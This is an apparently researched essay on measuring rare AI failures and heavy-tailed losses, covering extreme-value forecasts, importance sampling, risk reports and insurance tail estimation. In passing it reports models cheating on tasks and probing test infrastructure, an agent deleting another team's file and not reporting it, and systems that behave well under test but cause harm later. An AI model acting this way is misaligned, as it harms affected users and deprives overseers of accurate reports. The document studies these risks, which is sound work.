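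Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help in making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, because some forecasts were far off. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the simpler method's forecasts were too low in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme value method.

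The method did better at forecasting how many queries would exceed a given elicitation probability when none in the test set had done so. Its forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average, while the simpler method's were off by a factor of at least 2,000. The researchers also wrote multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and moving the model's own data elsewhere, and varied the instructions that set the model's role. Forecasts of how often the model would give misaligned answers were off by a factor of about 11. The researchers caution that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does on open-ended tasks.

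These errors are large compared with the effect of most safeguards, since halving a rate changes it by only 0.3 orders of magnitude. One experiment comes close to the comparison a funder needs. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose which of two models, one cheap and one expensive, would find the more dangerous query on a fixed budget. They chose correctly in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. Where the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time. On that evidence, the method could often detect a safeguard that cut the worst-case probability several hundredfold, but would probably miss one that halved it.

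The extrapolation also assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of queries, and they point out that real adversaries adapt to the model. They extrapolated by at most a factor of a thousand. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but checking this directly would require generating millions to billions of them.

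### When the forecast is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, scored real user prompts marked as toxic by the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The same forecast was lower than the highest score in the larger set for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they fitted the line to 250 prompts and checked it on another 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

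Some of the error comes from chance variation in the top few scores, which usually pushes the forecast up. Curvature in the tail can push it either way, and the forecast is too low if the scores climb faster than a straight line. The biggest problem is a rare and risky kind of input that is missing from the test set. Schwarzer and Niekum describe a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. A million test prompts would probably include no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in deployment would include about a hundred. A line fitted to the other prompts gives no information about these rare ones. The 3/n bound still holds because it does not depend on the shape of the tail, but after a million test prompts without a failure, it allows up to 30,000 failures in ten billion.

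To address this, they change the model. In each round of training, they randomly split a large set of tasks into a smaller set, which stands in for the test, and a larger set, which stands in for deployment. They use the smaller set to forecast the highest scores in the larger one, measure the error, and adjust the model to reduce it. More frequent failures could also make a model easier to forecast, so they keep only adjustments that would lower a task's risk score.

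In one experiment, on a language model instructed never to reveal a password, the training cut the squared error of the forecast on new tasks by a factor of about 60, and so the error itself by a factor of about 8. Training that only minimised the risk lowered the worst-case risk by about as much, but cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In a simulated grid, where an agent had to reach a goal and avoid rare traps, the squared error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as when the researchers trained the agent only for the best return. A gentler version of the training, applied to a small model on the toxic prompts, gave a median improvement of 3.3 times.

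These results show that making a model safer is partly separate from making its failures predictable. If safety training lowers every score by the same factor, the tail keeps its shape and the forecast can be as wrong as before. Forecastability training can correct only for risky kinds of task that appear in the large training set or resemble those that do.

### Searching where failures are likely

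For AI systems, importance sampling means concentrating the trials on inputs likely to cause failures. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 concerns a certain topic, and the model fails on 1% of those prompts and never on others. Its overall failure rate is one in a million. A tester who uses only prompts on that topic needs 2,400 prompts in each group, instead of 24 million, to show that an intervention has halved the rate. But the tester has to know which prompts are likely to cause failures. If the model also fails on one in a million of the remaining prompts, the true rate is about two in a million, and the tester misses about half of the failures.

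Schwarzer and Niekum object that importance sampling works by causing failures, which may itself be dangerous if the failures are severe. The Claude break-ins happened during tests, which lends the objection some support.

In 2024, Wu and Hilton studied a deliberately narrow case of rare outputs. They estimated how often a language model's most likely next output would be one particular word, or piece of a word, given prompts from an artificial distribution. They compared two methods, importance sampling and extrapolation from a distribution fitted to the scores the model gives its possible outputs.

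Both researchers also contributed to Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, which proposes a way to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without finding an input that causes one. The method relies on a detector that can recognise catastrophic outputs, which the researchers do not yet know how to build. The calculation starts with a probability distribution over inputs, such as a normal distribution in many dimensions. It then approximates the distribution of the network's activations (its internal values) one layer at a time, up to the detector. The last step estimates the probability that the detector would flag an output.

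To show how small a probability this could reach, the researchers imagine a detector that flags an output only if twenty internal features are all active at once. If each is active on one input in 100, and they are independent, the probability is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is too small to measure by sampling. But this figure depends on the features being independent. If some hidden cause, present in one input in a billion, activated all twenty, the true probability would be at least 10^−9, which is 10^31 times higher.

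The researchers worry about a system that behaves well whenever it seems to be under test and causes harm later. They argue that even a crude estimate of the probability of catastrophe could expose such a system, because one that sometimes chooses to cause a catastrophe should have a far higher probability of doing so than one that could cause it only by accident. In their experiments, however, the approach had not outperformed importance sampling.

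### Failure rates measured in 2026

Testers often publish failure rates of around one percent or more, which are high enough to measure by counting failures. Gray Swan, a security company, launched a public record of safety tests called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a benchmark for reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gray Swan also runs public competitions to break models' safeguards, and 157,308 of one set of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, or 2.8%.

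In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports a cheating rate of 62.8% for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. He also describes one of the failures, in which an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

Showing that an intervention halves a failure rate of 0.8% takes about 3,000 runs in each group, which is practical. At higher rates, a modest experiment can measure an intervention's effect quite precisely. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. Telling the models not to cheat and warning them of the consequences reduced their propensity to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. If those figures are shares of the 506 runs under each set of instructions, the drop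 is about ten standard errors. With a failure rate of one in a million, the same experiment would almost certainly have recorded no failures under any of the instructions.

The details of the result give reason not to assume that it holds for rare failures. The instructions increased cheating in four models, and across the experiment the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's infrastructure. The remaining failures were therefore a different mix from those the instructions had prevented. An instruction that removes three quarters of common failures might remove nearly all of the rare, severe ones, or hardly any.

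Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a sign of trouble where the stakes are higher. A model that cheats less may well be less likely to fail severely. But estimating expected value also requires knowing how much the chance of a severe failure falls when the cheating rate falls by one percentage point, and the benchmark does not measure that.

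### Low risk and the credit due to safeguards

Developers also publish judgements of the overall risk from their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. It states its main claims in words, such as that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's rating for this area had risen from "very low" to "low". An estimator has to turn such words into numbers to use them in a calculation, and one reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 5% while another takes it to mean 0.1%.

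In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly lightweight, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions.

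An estimate of what a safeguard achieves depends as much on why the risk is low as on how low it is. Suppose everyone agrees that the risk with a safeguard in place is 1 in 10,000. If the risk would have been 1 in 9,000 without the safeguard, the reduction is 1 in 90,000. If it would have been 1 in 100, the reduction is nearly 900 times larger. The current risk is the same in both cases, so a report that establishes only the current risk cannot show which reduction is right.

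A risk that is low because models have limited abilities may rise as models improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered another danger, that of AI systems automating AI research. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A safeguard that adds little today could matter more with the next model or stop working, and a test on the current model would not show which.

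### From one system to the chance of catastrophe

Halving a system's failure rate does not necessarily halve the chance that it ever fails. Over n uses, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the failure rate per use. If p is one in a million, halving it lowers that chance from 9.5% to 4.9% over 100,000 uses, but only from 99.995% to 99.3% over ten million. If a single failure were enough for a catastrophe, an intervention that looked equally good in testing would reduce the risk by almost half in the first case and by less than 1% in the second. Jones and colleagues note that deployed language models handle billions of queries a day.

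A single failure is rarely enough to cause a catastrophe, and whether it leads to one depends mostly on factors outside the system under test. Other safeguards may catch the failure, or people may notice it in time. Other developers may not adopt the intervention, and one of their systems may cause the catastrophe instead.

Testing can measure little of the estimate for the example programme. One way to get its net reduction of 1 in 200,000 is to assume a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, 1% of which comes from the kind of failure the programme studies. The programme halves that part of the risk, but only in the 1% of cases where the relevant developer adopts its results. Multiplying 10%, 1%, 1% and one half gives 1 in 200,000. An experiment could measure the one half, at least for failures that happen often enough to count. The other three numbers describe the world as a whole, and no experiment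 can rerun history. Even if one could, detecting a change of 1 in 200,000 against a risk of 10% would take about 29 billion histories with the programme and as many without it.

Those three numbers therefore come from expert judgement, and the experts have little evidence to use. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the risk that more capable AI systems will work against human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether developers' training has only taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks.

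If each of the three judgements could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, in the sense used earlier, the 90% range of their product runs from 1/54 to 54 times its central value. Even if the one half were measured exactly and the value at stake were fixed at its mean of 90 billion lives, the example programme's cost per life could be from about 40 cents to $1,200.

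## Estimating the tail of losses from data

The range from 40 cents to $1,200 per life depends on an assumed mean for the value at stake, and most of that mean comes from the far tail. Insurers estimate the tail for recurring hazards, such as storms, fraud and computer outages, from records of past losses. AI has no long record of large losses, so analysts have to use the tail of a similar hazard or argue for one from theory.

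### The Hill estimator

The standard method uses only the largest losses. The analyst sorts the losses from largest to smallest, X₁, X₂ and so on, and chooses how many of them, m, to treat as the tail. The Hill estimator of the tail index is then

α = 1 ÷ [(ln(X₁/Xₘ₊₁) + ln(X₂/Xₘ₊₁) + … + ln(Xₘ/Xₘ₊₁)) ÷ m]

The Hill estimate of the tail exponent α is one over the average log-ratio of each of the m largest losses to the (m+1)th largest. If the tail follows a power law, these log-ratios have an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, so their average estimates the tail shape k = 1/α. The average of m exponential values has a relative standard error of 1/√m, so the estimate of α has a standard error of about α/√m.

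Suppose the six largest losses on record are $100 million, $40 million, $25 million, $16 million, $12 million and $10 million. With m = 5, the ratios of the five largest losses to the sixth are 10, 4, 2.5, 1.6 and 1.2. Their natural logarithms average 1.05, so the estimate of α is 0.95, which implies an infinite mean. The standard error is 0.43, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.8. If the largest loss had been $50 million, the estimate would be 1.10, which would imply a finite mean.

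A small m leaves a lot of random error in the estimate, while a large m includes ordinary losses that do not follow the power law. Analysts therefore draw a Hill plot, which shows the estimate for every value of m, and look for a stretch where it is roughly level. In the example, values of m from 2 to 5 give estimates of 1.08, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.95. Chen and Wang give a rule of thumb that m should be 1% to 5% of the sample. They show a Hill plot for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta that levels off at about 0.85, but mention one for AT&T's stock that never levels off.

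### Fitting a distribution above a threshold

The peaks-over-threshold method fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed a chosen threshold. In this distribution, the probability of an excess greater than y is (1 + ky/β)^(−1/k), where k is the tail shape and β sets the scale. The method uses this distribution because of a theorem that, for a broad class of loss distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold come close to this form.

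The method can also detect tails that are not heavy. A k of zero gives an exponential tail and a negative k gives a finite maximum, whereas the Hill estimator always returns a power law. But the method estimates k less precisely. With maximum likelihood, the standard error of k is about (1 + k)/√m, compared with k/√m for the Hill estimator, which makes it about twice as large near α = 1.1.

Analysts often check the fit by plotting the average excess against the threshold, which should give a straight line. Chen and Wang point out that this check fails when the mean is infinite, because the true average excess is then infinite at every threshold.

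### How many losses it takes

With α = 1.1 and 50 losses in the tail, the standard error of the Hill estimate is 0.16 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.4. Across that interval, the mean of a Pareto distribution ranges from 3.5 times the distribution's minimum to infinity.

An interval centred on 1.1 excludes 1 only if the tail contains at least about 465 losses. If the tail is the top 5% of the record, that requires a record of about 9,300 losses. Even then, random error would leave 1 inside the interval about half the time. Reducing that to one time in five would require about 900 losses in the tail.

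These figures assume that the losses are independent and follow an exact power law above the threshold. Real records meet neither condition exactly, and insurers' records have further gaps. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (Albrecher and Beirlant, 2025) explains that a reinsurer, which insures other insurers, often sees a claim only up to the limit of its contract. Liability claims can also take decades to settle, and until then the amount paid is only a lower bound on the loss. An analyst who treats such amounts as final will estimate too light a tail. Analysts can correct for these gaps, and for a known maximum loss.

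### Published estimates for comparable hazards

Many estimates of the tail index α lie close to 1, the boundary between a finite and an infinite mean. Chen and Wang report indices from 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses, which come from events such as fraud and failed systems. Six of the eight business lines had estimates below 1, but only two were significantly below it. For marine liability insurance, Albrecher and Beirlant show a Hill plot with estimates of 1/α between 0.8 and 1.1, so α is between about 0.9 and 1.25. They call the existence of the mean "questionable".

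Cyber losses are the closest of these hazards to AI failures, and estimates for them differ most. Chen and Wang's range of 0.6 to 0.7 comes partly from *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019), which picked out cyber incidents from a database of operational losses. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) used losses that the US company Advisen collected from news reports, regulators and other public sources. Cyentia's report on extreme cyber losses, *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme*, also uses Advisen's data.

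Two other papers used records filed by victims. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) studied complaints to the French Gendarmerie, a national police force. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) grouped insurance claims into more than 150 events that each hit several organisations. It measured an event's size by its number of victims and found that each tenfold increase in size made an event five to seven times less likely.

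| Source | Losses studied | Tail index α | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malavasi and colleagues | Companies, from public sources | below 0.5 | infinite |
| Eling and Wirfs | Cyber incidents in an operational loss database | 0.6 to 0.7 | infinite |
| Henderson and colleagues | Events with several victims, from insurance claims | 0.7 to 0.85 | infinite |
| Dacorogna and colleagues | Mostly individuals, from police complaints | 1.24 | finite |
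| Cyentia | Incidents, from public sources | none (lognormal) | finite |

### Why studies of cyber losses disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from where each group starts the tail. A lognormal distribution always has a finite mean, but the Hill estimator gives it a low tail index if the threshold is low. For a very large sample from a lognormal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 3, as in the example programme, the estimator returns 0.42 from the top half of the sample, 0.80 from the top 5%, 0.98 from the top 1% and 1.20 from the top 0.1%. A single distribution with a finite mean can therefore produce nearly every value in the table.

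This could explain why Malavasi and colleagues found an infinite mean in data from the same provider whose losses, according to Cyentia, "neatly fit a lognormal distribution". They computed Hill estimates over a range of thresholds, but for generalized Pareto distributions they chose the lowest threshold at which a statistical test did not reject the fit. For unauthorised data collection, this threshold put all 113 losses in the tail, including one of $50. A test on so few losses has little power to reject a poor fit, so the lack of a rejection is weak evidence that a $50 loss and a $5 billion loss follow the same power law.

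Different methods can also give different estimates for the same losses. Dacorogna and colleagues got 1.24 with their own algorithm, which fits the ordinary losses and the tail together. For the roughly 3,000 losses above the same threshold of about €10,000, a maximum-likelihood fit gave about 1.02, with a 95% range from 0.97 to 1.08, and the Hill estimator gave 1.04. Dacorogna and colleagues prefer their algorithm because the other two fits overestimate the chance of the most extreme losses. Rules that started the tail at about the top 2.5% of losses gave 1.15 to 1.17, while rules that started it within the top 0.6% gave 1.37 to 1.61. A lognormal distribution would produce estimates that rise with the threshold like this, although chance could also explain some of the rise.

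The victims differ too. Chen and Wang report that firm sizes follow a power law with α close to 1. If a firm's loss is proportional to its size, firm losses will have a tail index near 1 even though no firm can lose more than it has. Individuals filed most of the French complaints, including most of those with the largest losses, so there is no reason to expect their losses to have the same tail.

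Public databases also miss many losses, and which ones they miss affects the estimate. *Modelling maximum cyber incident losses*, a study of German organisations, warns that such databases are especially incomplete for smaller firms and smaller events. If a loss ten times as large is 1.6 times as likely to be recorded, the recorded losses have a tail index 0.2 lower than that of all losses, enough to turn 1.1 into 0.9. Malavasi and colleagues could use only 3,792 of the 132,126 events in Advisen's data, because the rest lacked a loss figure or details of the company.

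The recorded amounts may be wrong. Dacorogna and colleagues checked the 1,100 largest French complaints by hand and found that the most common error was a missing decimal point, which turned €500.00 into €50,000. The same mistake in the largest loss of the six-loss example would lower the estimate of α from 0.95 to 0.51.

Using victim counts in place of money adds another assumption, about how the cost of an event grows with its number of victims. If cost is proportional to the number of victims and the tail index for victims is 0.8, the index for costs is also 0.8. If cost grows only as the 0.75 power of the number of victims, the index for costs is 1.07, and the mean cost is finite.

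These choices have large practical effects. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, compared tail estimators on Advisen's data, including some that set aside the largest and most doubtful losses. Depending on the method, premiums ranged from affordable to so high that the risk was uninsurable. The published estimates support treating cyber losses as very heavy-tailed, but they do not settle whether the mean is finite.

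### Borrowing a distribution for AI

Insurers sometimes have to price a risk that has no past losses. Albrecher and Beirlant describe how insurers combine data from related risks with expert opinion. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes doing the same for AI and illustrates it with a simulated delivery business in which AI takes over some of the work.

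One version starts with a distribution of outcomes for existing machines, such as the picking times of warehouse robots without AI. With a small probability ε, the model replaces the ordinary outcome with a draw from a generalized Pareto distribution, to allow for extreme AI failures. Experts choose ε and the tail shape k, and analysts revise both as incidents occur.

The expected loss then depends heavily on the experts' choice of k. Suppose one failure in 1,000 is extreme and the scale β is $100 million. Extreme failures add $200,000 to the average loss per failure if k is 0.5 and $1 million if k is 0.9. If k is 1, the average is infinite. Collecting 50 extreme failures would take about 50,000 failures, and we cannot tell from 50 extreme failures whether the average is finite.

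In Perrier's other version, analysts start by giving the AI system exactly the same distribution as the system it replaces. They refit it as data arrive and switch to a heavier-tailed distribution if the fit is poor. The example uses a Weibull distribution, whose mean and variance are always finite. If one failure in 1,000 is extreme, there is a 61% chance that the first 500 failures include no extreme one, so the Weibull could appear to fit for a long time. The method suits frequent failures, because the data soon correct a bad starting guess, but when failures are rare the estimate stays close to the distribution borrowed from the old system.

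The choice of which hazard to borrow from is also a judgement. Among published tail indices for cyber losses, 1.24 gives a Pareto tail with a mean of about five times the threshold, while 0.65 gives one with an infinite mean. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, uses cyber and software losses to check that its range of loss sizes is plausible, but not to estimate how often AI agents will cause claims.

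### Heavy tails from threshold effects

It may be possible to argue for a heavy tail without loss data. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) starts from a quantity that varies at random, such as the computing power behind an AI system or the strength of attacks on it. While this quantity is below a critical value, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero, but above that value the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a harmful one. Perrier concludes that the chance of a very large loss is nearly the same as the chance of crossing the critical value, and that losses have a Pareto-like tail.

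A sudden jump does not produce a heavy tail on its own. If every crossing caused the same $1 billion loss, the mean and variance would both be finite. The theorem applies only if the loss grows without limit as the quantity approaches the critical value from above, which would produce a heavy tail. If the loss is proportional to 1/d^r, where d is the distance past the critical value, then α is 1/r, provided the quantity has a positive probability density at the critical value.

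But in that case the largest losses come from systems that have only just crossed. The theorem instead counts every crossing beyond a small margin that shrinks to zero as the loss grows. Taken literally, the theorem implies that an arbitrarily large loss is almost as likely as a crossing of any size.

In Perrier's main example, a standard model called a fold, the size of the harmful state instead grows with the square root of d, so a system that has only just crossed does little harm, and a very large loss requires a very large d. The tail then depends on the distribution the modeller chooses for the varying quantity. If that distribution is normal and the loss is proportional to a power of the harmful state, all the averages are finite. If it is a Pareto distribution with α = 3 and the loss is proportional to the fourth power of the state, the loss has a tail index of 1.5 and infinite variance.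 Perrier acknowledges that several kinds of tail are possible before adopting a generalized Pareto distribution. The heavy tail in this example is therefore an assumption, which the paper does not support with measurements from real AI systems.

### Signs of growing losses

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) see "signs of thickening tails" in public incidents. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and a court later made the airline honour it. In 2025, a solar company sued Google over false statements in its AI search results that had allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. According to the report, wrongful-death lawsuits could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

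The largest loss tends to rise as incidents become more common, even if the tail stays the same. Trout and colleagues estimate that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. (Usage grew faster, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.) The largest of n draws from a Pareto distribution grows in proportion to n^(1/α). Four times as many incidents would therefore typically make the largest loss four times as big at α = 1 and about eight times as big at α = 0.65.

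The rise from a disputed airfare to tens of millions of dollars is much larger than that. However, these are well-known cases, and they may not be the largest losses of their years. Courts may also reduce or reject the sums in the lawsuits. Even if losses are growing, they may all be growing by the same factor as companies give AI more important work. That would raise the mean but leave α unchanged, because the Hill estimator uses only ratios between losses.

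Comparing Hill estimates from different years could distinguish a heavier tail from a general increase in losses. With 50 tail losses in each year, α would have to fall from 1.1 to about 0.7 for the change to stand out from random error. Trout and colleagues write that the losses could become heavy-tailed if people make little effort to control the largest ones, but they do not claim to have measured such a change.

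They also report that companies depend on a few AI developers, three of which account for more than 80% of deployments. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, consider this the clearest new problem for insurers, because one faulty model could cause losses at many insured companies at once.

Suppose each of 10,000 companies has a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000. The expected total loss is $10 million a year whether the losses are independent or all happen together. The standard deviation is about $1 million if they are independent and $100 million if they happen together. Very large total losses are therefore much more likely when the losses happen together, but the variance is still finite. The variance would be infinite only if the number of companies affected or the loss at each one had a heavy enough tail.

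### Catastrophes of a new kind

Tail estimates are most useful when future losses come from the same causes as past ones. Henderson and colleagues assume that small cyber events and catastrophes follow one distribution. As evidence, they note that all four known cyber catastrophes in the period they studied ranked among the ten largest events by number of victims. They extrapolate to an event 100 times as large as the biggest of 2020 to 2024. They expect such an event about once every 206 years and estimate that it would cause losses of $100 billion to $250 billion.

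Extending the same line by another factor of 1,000, with α = 0.8, gives a loss of $100 trillion or more about once every 52,000 years. Nothing in the data supports that figure. Stolen data and failed software updates may never cause losses on that scale, while an AI system that escaped human control could do so by means that no insurance claim has recorded. If such a catastrophe had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, it would be about 50 times as likely as the extended line implies, but a 30-year record would still have a 97% chance of containing no example of it.

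The tail may also change shape beyond the largest losses in the data. Albrecher and Beirlant note that insurers may inspect the largest claims more closely, which makes the tail lighter than one would estimate from smaller claims. A disaster that overwhelms the institutions meant to contain it could make the tail heavier. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew cover and companies stopped adopting AI.

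AI is also changing so quickly that by the time a loss record is long enough to estimate a tail index, most of its losses will have come from systems much less capable than those then in use. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate, task length would grow about 33,000-fold over the five years that Henderson and colleagues' claims cover.

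An analyst can use loss records to estimate losses from AI accidents that resemble past ones, such as outages and data breaches, and give a new kind of catastrophe its own probability and value at stake. The example programme does this. Its lognormal value at stake describes uncertainty about how many lives would be lost if humanity lost its future, and a tail index for cyber losses cannot reduce that uncertainty.

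## Setting an upper limit on what is at stake

Analysts who cannot measure the tail of the value at stake can still set an upper limit on it, because even a civilisation that filled the reachable universe would run out of matter and energy. The mean is then finite, as it is with capped losses, but it may depend mostly on where the limit is set.

### How the mean depends on the limit

If we count every value above a limit B as B, a Pareto distribution with minimum value 1 and tail exponent α has a mean of 1 + (B^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α), or 1 + ln B when α = 1. The table compares three such distributions with a log-uniform distribution, which gives every order of magnitude between 1 and B the same probability.

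| Distribution | Mean with a limit of 10^6 | Mean with a limit of 10^9 | Mean with a limit of 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1.2 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Pareto, α = 1 | 14.8 | 21.7 | 28.6 |
| Pareto, α = 0.7 | 208 | 1,668 | 13,270 |
| Log-uniform | 72,000 | 48 million | 36 billion |

When the tail index α is 1.2, the upper limit has little effect on the mean. When α is 1, each thousandfold increase in the limit adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9, to the mean. When α is 0.7, the same increase multiplies the mean by 1,000^0.3, or about 8. For the log-uniform distribution, the mean is roughly B/ln B, where B is the limit, so the same increase multiplies the mean by several hundred.

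If a quantity is given a log-uniform distribution, the choice of upper limit largely determines its expected value, because 90% of the mean comes from the top order of magnitude. The distribution appeals to people who have no idea how large a quantity is, because it favours no order of magnitude over another.

Without a limit, the example programme's mean value at stake is 90 billion lives. A limit of 8 billion lives, roughly the number of people now alive, cuts that mean to 2.9 billion and raises the cost per life from $22 to about $690. The cost per life is $62 with a limit of 1 trillion lives and $23 with a limit of 1 quadrillion.

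### The shadow mean

When the maximum is known, an analyst can fit a heavy tail to the data without letting the fitted distribution exceed that maximum. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) proposes a method. Let Y be the size of an event, L the smallest size that counts and H the largest possible size.

1. Replace each Y with Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)), which has no upper limit.
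2. Fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the values of Z, using the methods for unlimited losses.
3. Convert the fitted distribution back to Y and compute its mean, which they call the shadow mean.

The conversion barely changes the size of ordinary events but greatly enlarges those near the maximum, H. If L is tiny compared with H, an event at 1% of H grows by only 0.5%, while one at 50% becomes 0.69H and one at 99% becomes 4.6H.

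*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the method to pandemic deaths, with the world's population as the maximum. Past pandemics look like draws from a distribution with an infinite mean because none has come near that maximum, so the data cannot distinguish a very distant limit from no limit. For wars, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) reports a finite shadow standard deviation of 308 million casualties, counting only conflicts with at least 145,000 casualties. This is about three times the standard deviation of the recorded wars.

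The shadow mean still depends on the maximum, H. If Z is a Pareto variable with α = 0.7 and H is a million times L, the shadow mean is 186 times L. Counting values above H as H gives 208 times L, and discarding them gives 145 times L. The choice of H matters more than these differences, since raising H a thousandfold multiplies the shadow mean by about 8. The method therefore suits estimates of deaths among people now alive, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many people might live in the future.

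### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists argued over a similar problem in climate policy. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked how much consumption society should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption about two centuries from now. His answer, the dismal theorem, is that this amount can be arbitrarily large.

The model sets present consumption at 1 and writes C for future consumption after climate damage. The value of an extra unit is proportional to C^(−η), where η measures people's aversion to risk, so an extra unit is worth more to people who have less. With η = 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. The price is the average of C^(−η) over all possible futures, multiplied by a discount factor for the delay.

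If the logarithm of C is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, the average of C^(−η) is e^(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite for every s. With η = 2 and μ = 0, it is 7.4 when s is 1, 66 million when s is 3 and 5 × 10^21 when s is 5.

But nobody knows s. Weitzman assumes that, before seeing any data, a person gives large values of s a probability that falls as a power of s. A finite number of observations makes this probability fall faster, but still only as a power. The average of C^(−η) grows as the exponential of s², so averaging it over the possible values of s gives infinity. The Student t distribution for ln C leads to the same result. Weitzman extends the argument to many distributions other than the normal, and to any utility function under which relative risk aversion stays above some positive minimum.

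He keeps the price that society should pay finite by setting a floor under consumption, which he derives from what society would pay to reduce a small risk of its own destruction. If avoiding that destruction is worth 100 times annual consumption per person, about the usual figure for one human life, the floor is 1% of present consumption. If it is worth 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%. The theorem, stated formally, is that the price rises without limit as the value of avoiding destruction rises.

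In Weitzman's example, a value of 1,000 means that society would give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ended all life. The same formula gives 33% at a value of 100 and 98% at 10,000. Weitzman thinks the value can be known to within about a factor of ten at best.

### Bounded utility and lighter tails

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replies that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, one of which is that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), he imagines an asteroid that might end all consumption and that society could deflect for $10 trillion. With an unbounded utility function, society should pay even if the chance of an impact were 10^(−1,000,000). People do not behave this way, and Nordhaus suggests treating near-zero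 consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, considers this the most convincing of the objections. He replaces Weitzman's utility function with one that stays finite at zero consumption, which makes the price finite even for a very heavy tail. However, the price changes by a factor of about 100 million as one parameter of the function goes from 0.001 to 1, and becomes stable only above 1.

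Millner adds that choosing between policies may be easier than calculating the price. He cites a theorem by Chichilnisky that, if utility is bounded, events of small enough probability cannot reverse a strict preference for one policy over another. But how small the probability must be depends on the bound. If an outcome is a trillion times as bad as the average difference between two policies, a change of one in a trillion in its probability can still reverse the preference.

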